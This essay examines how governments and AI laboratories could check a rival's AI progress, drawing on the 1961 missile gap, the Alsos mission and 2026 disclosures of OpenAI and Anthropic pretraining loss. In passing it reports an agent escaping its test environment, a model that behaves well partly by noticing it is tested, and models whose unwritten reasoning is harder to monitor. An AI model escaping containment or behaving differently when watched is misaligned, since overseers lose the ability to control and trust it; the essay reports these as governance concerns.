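In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) reject an American government project to win the AI race. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, and they think the project carries high risks of war and of losing control of AI. The project would need a lead over other countries, and they list how to measure that lead as one of the questions researchers must still answer. They would prefer an internationally agreed halt, which would also require estimates of rivals,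 because each government would need to know whether the others had stopped.

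## What corrects a misreading

A government that agreed to halt AI development would need a way to discover that it was wrong about a rival. American intelligence discovered such errors in 1944–45, when it learned that Germany had no atomic bomb, and in 1961, when it learned that the Soviet Union had hardly any long-range missiles. Neither discovery stopped the American programme that the mistaken belief had helped to justify.

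### The missile gap

In August 1958, ten months after Sputnik, American intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. They had watched test launches but had seen no missiles in service, so they estimated what Soviet factories could produce. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the "missile gap".

U-2 spy planes had flown over the Soviet Union since 1956 and found no missile bases apart from test sites. But they had photographed only part of the country, so the US Air Force could argue that the missiles were in the areas not yet photographed. On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph Plesetsk, a suspected base in the north, and the overflights ended.

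That August an American Corona satellite returned its first capsule of film, which covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together. The first Soviet intercontinental missile was enormous and needed a railway line to its launch pad. Once analysts knew what a base looked like, they could search along the railways. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for Britain and the United States, also reported that the force was small.

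| When | What the number describes | Soviet intercontinental missiles |
|---|---|---|
| August 1958 | What the Soviets could have by 1961 or 1962 | 500 |
| June 1961 | Launchers in service, though the air force thought there were more | 50–100 |
| September 1961 | Launchers in service | 10–25 |
| Known later | Launchers at Plesetsk in 1961 | 4 |

Finding nothing was weak evidence while most of the Soviet Union was out of sight, but it became strong once the satellites had photographed most of the likely areas, because the Soviets could no longer hide a large force there.

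The build-up continued regardless. In February 1961 Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, told reporters that he saw no gap, and the White House disowned the remark. In March Kennedy asked Congress to speed up the Polaris missile submarine programme and double Minuteman missile production capacity. He kept both programmes after the September estimate. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minutemen, 54 larger Titan missiles and 656 missiles on submarines.

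Some of Kennedy's advisers thought a few hundred Minutemen would be enough. According to the journalist David Halberstam, McNamara agreed with them but said 950 was the smallest number he could take to Congress. The air force wanted far more than 1,000, so the better intelligence may at least have helped him refuse that.

In a 1967 speech, McNamara said that the Soviets had few missiles in 1961 but could have built many, and that he had insured against that. With better information about their plans, he said, the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal. He was defending his record, but the timing supports him. A missile ordered in 1961 entered service years later, so he needed to know what force the Soviets would have in the mid-1960s, and the photographs showed only the force they had in 1961.

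The Soviets also reacted to the correction. In October 1961 McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, gave a speech that let Khrushchev know Washington had seen through his boasts. The next year Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba, and historians count the exposed Soviet weakness among his motives. The Soviet Union then built intercontinental missiles so quickly that by about 1970 it had more than the United States.

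### Alsos

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, helped set up the Alsos mission in late 1943 to find out how far Germany had got with a bomb. British intelligence already doubted that there was a large German programme, but Groves would not rely on that. Alsos soldiers and scientists followed the advancing armies to seize papers, laboratories and people.

Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific leader, was a Dutch-born physicist. After the Allies took Strasbourg in November 1944, he read papers that the German physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker had left there. They showed that Germany had not yet achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction, which the Americans had done in December 1942. Some officials wondered whether the Germans had planted the papers. In April 1945 the mission found the German reactor in a cave at Haigerloch, in south-western Germany, and it had never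 sustained a chain reaction. That August, hidden microphones in an English country house recorded captured German physicists refusing at first to believe the news of Hiroshima. The reactor and the recordings made it very unlikely that the papers were forged.

Goudsmit recalled telling an American officer it was wonderful that the Germans had no bomb, because the Americans would not need to use theirs. The officer replied that if the Americans had such a weapon, they would use it. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, left the Manhattan Project at the end of 1944 after hearing that Germany had given up on a bomb. Nearly everyone else stayed, and few of them had heard the news.

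By then the project had other purposes. Its leaders had discussed a Japanese target in 1943, and in September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that they might use the bomb against Japan. Germany's defeat did not make the work less urgent. Groves pushed for a test before Truman met Stalin at Potsdam, and the scientists carried it out the day before the conference opened. Rotblat left the project because the German threat was his reason for working on the bomb, but the government had acquired other reasons, which Goudsmit's findings did not affect.

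### Ways of checking a rival's AI

Testing a released model is the most reliable check on a rival's AI. CAISI's tests showed that DeepSeek's V4 Pro trailed American models by about eight months, while DeepSeek's own benchmarks had suggested two. Testing reveals little about the tester unless the model runs on the developer's servers, where the developer can see which dangerous tasks the tester cares about. But *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to speeding up AI research are becoming harder to measure, even in public models. Tests also show what a rival has already released and, like McNamara's photographs, reveal little about what it will have next year.

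Outside assessors can see unreleased models, as METR did at Anthropic. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to admit *embedded evaluators*, outsiders with access much like an employee's who would test the internal models most likely to speed up research. These evaluators would inevitably learn trade secrets, so a company will want to control what they publish, and Anthropic removed much of METR's evidence. Rivals must then trust the assessor's conclusions without seeing much of the evidence, which OpenAI might do with METR but Chinese officials have little reason to do.

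Data centres are the closest parallel to missile bases. Governments already track chip exports, and American lawmakers have proposed that exported chips report their location. These reports would improve estimates of how many chips each country has, but closer inspection of data centres would expose a company's customers and experiments.

The number of operations used to train a model has also become a poor guide to its capability. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that led the field, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. 机器之心 notes that laws in California and New York use that number to decide which models count as frontier models. An inspector who looked only for very large training runs would have missed some of the leading models. Computing power still matters for experiments and later stages of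 training, so a national total remains informative.

Official talks can reveal a rival's intentions, which tests of its models cannot. On 20 September the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent kept chip export controls out of the discussion. Within a week Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to a channel for serious incidents and a regular dialogue. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

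In November Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that he expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing models before release. A government that intends to race can still promise not to, so the promise should change a rival's estimate very little. An accident report is more believable because it reveals a weakness, which is also why governments will hesitate to make one. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add safeguards because he wanted to keep the American lead.

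A government can also assign a team to argue against its own prevailing estimate. This reveals nothing to the rival, but the team can be as wrong as the analysts it criticises. In 1976 the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, let outside panels challenge the agency's view of Soviet forces, after critics complained that it had underestimated the missile build-up of the 1960s. The best-known panel, Team B, consisted largely of people who already thought the agency too trusting. It found no sign that the Soviets could detect submarines by means other than sound, but suggested that they might have deployed such a system anyway. It also expected the Soviets to have about 500 of the new Backfire bombers by early 1984, more than twice as many as they had by then.

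Israeli military intelligence has kept a devil's advocate unit since the surprise attack of 1973, but it was surprised again in October 2023. Analysts can overestimate a rival as well as underestimate it, so it would be safer to have two such teams, one arguing that the rival is stronger than analysts think and the other that it is weaker.

### The exchange over perplexity

In late 2026 two frontier laboratories began to publish figures about models that outsiders could not test. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released the *perplexity* scores of the company's models, which measure how well each predicts text. A model reads a passage one piece at a time and gives a probability, p, to the piece that actually comes next. The published number is the average of −ln p over all N pieces:

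L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Researchers call L the log-perplexity or *pretraining loss*, and lower is better. They measure it after *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, and before *reinforcement learning*, which rewards it for completing tasks. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, the loss of its models fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and to 0.732 for a model it had not released. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the right piece rose from 37 per cent for GPT-3.5 to 48 per cent for the unreleased model.

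Pachocki wanted laboratories to promise not to cross shared limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they understood their models better and could monitor them properly. He also wanted them to check one another's safety claims (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). He admitted that publishing "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

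On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took up the idea, proposing that developers limit how far AI may exceed human ability and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. Shared rules would keep cautious laboratories from falling behind. They said OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from its test environment. But they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a laboratory that broke it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

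Two days after Pachocki's essay, METR published an analysis of his data, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). It plotted the pretraining loss of 13 models by date and fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that month and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. The fit excluded the unreleased model.

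The figures do not show why the loss began to fall so fast. A forum commenter, gw (2026), argued in *gw's Shortform* that METR should have included an ordinary explanation: OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. Mowshowitz likewise sees little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Mowshowitz also reports, but doubts, the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, though OpenAI concedes that its sample of code was small.

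On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered OpenAI "in kind" by publishing his own company's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 in March 2023 to 0.250 in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. By November an unreleased model had reached 0.225, or about 0.043 a year. Anthropic's rate of progress roughly doubled, while OpenAI's rose sevenfold. This comparison uses only three of Anthropic's points, and the companies measured loss on different scales. Still, it suggests that much of OpenAI's jump was recovery from its own delay, as gw argued.

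Kaplan thinks loss is an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit, mainly because it leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. 机器之心 gives the numbers for four OpenAI models.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

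A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was much more capable, so loss alone cannot rank models by capability. A limit could still slow progress. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity improve about half as fast as the best open-weight models. This suggests that a limit could at most halve the pace of progress, though Ivanov is unsure that the result applies to closed models.

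Kaplan also objects that the measure is easy to game. A developer could make its loss look worse by changing the last stage of pretraining, and this would do it almost no harm because customers pay for the finished model. To score badly on a test of finished models, it would have to sell a worse product or lie. This prediction is reasonable but untested, since no developer has yet faced a limit it might want to evade.

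He still worries that laboratories held back on pretraining would rely more heavily on reinforcement learning, in which one badly designed reward can teach a model to misbehave. Arms control offers a precedent for this shift. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of missile launchers, which satellites could count, but did not limit warheads, and both then fitted several warheads to each missile. Kaplan's direct evidence is weaker. Across four recent Claude models, those with stronger pretraining misbehaved less in automated tests, but the best behaved was also the best at noticing that it was being tested. He concedes that models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor.

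Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add tests of finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. He also supports having laboratories wait some days before using a new internal model for their own research. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) similarly thinks that how much of the work of building models AI does and how well monitoring of AI is progressing deserve as much attention as performance.

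### When openness calms and when it spurs

The published figures have already corrected many people's belief that pretraining no longer produced much improvement. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took OpenAI's data as proof that it still does. Outsiders also learned that Anthropic's best internal model scored 186.3 on the company's index, against 179.4 for its best released model. A rival that had imagined a much larger hidden lead now has less reason to hurry.

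A rival that had not suspected a hidden lead has more reason to hurry once it learns of one. Openness calms only those who feared worse than the truth and, like Rotblat, can still act on the news. Among close competitors, accurate figures can make everyone less careful, as the race models predict. A laboratory that publishes its progress curve shows competitors how fast it is moving, but explaining how it made that progress would help them catch up.

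Exposing one side's weakness, as Gilpatric did, gives that side a motive to build. The 1972 counts were more reassuring because both governments had accepted a ceiling, could check each other by satellite and had promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. Altman and Brockman's proposal has no ceiling yet and nobody to check it, so for now the loss figures are closer in effect to Gilpatric's speech than to the 1972 counts. OpenAI and Anthropic could provide some of the missing checks without a treaty by letting their embedded evaluators confirm publicly that a pause such as OpenAI's in September had happened.
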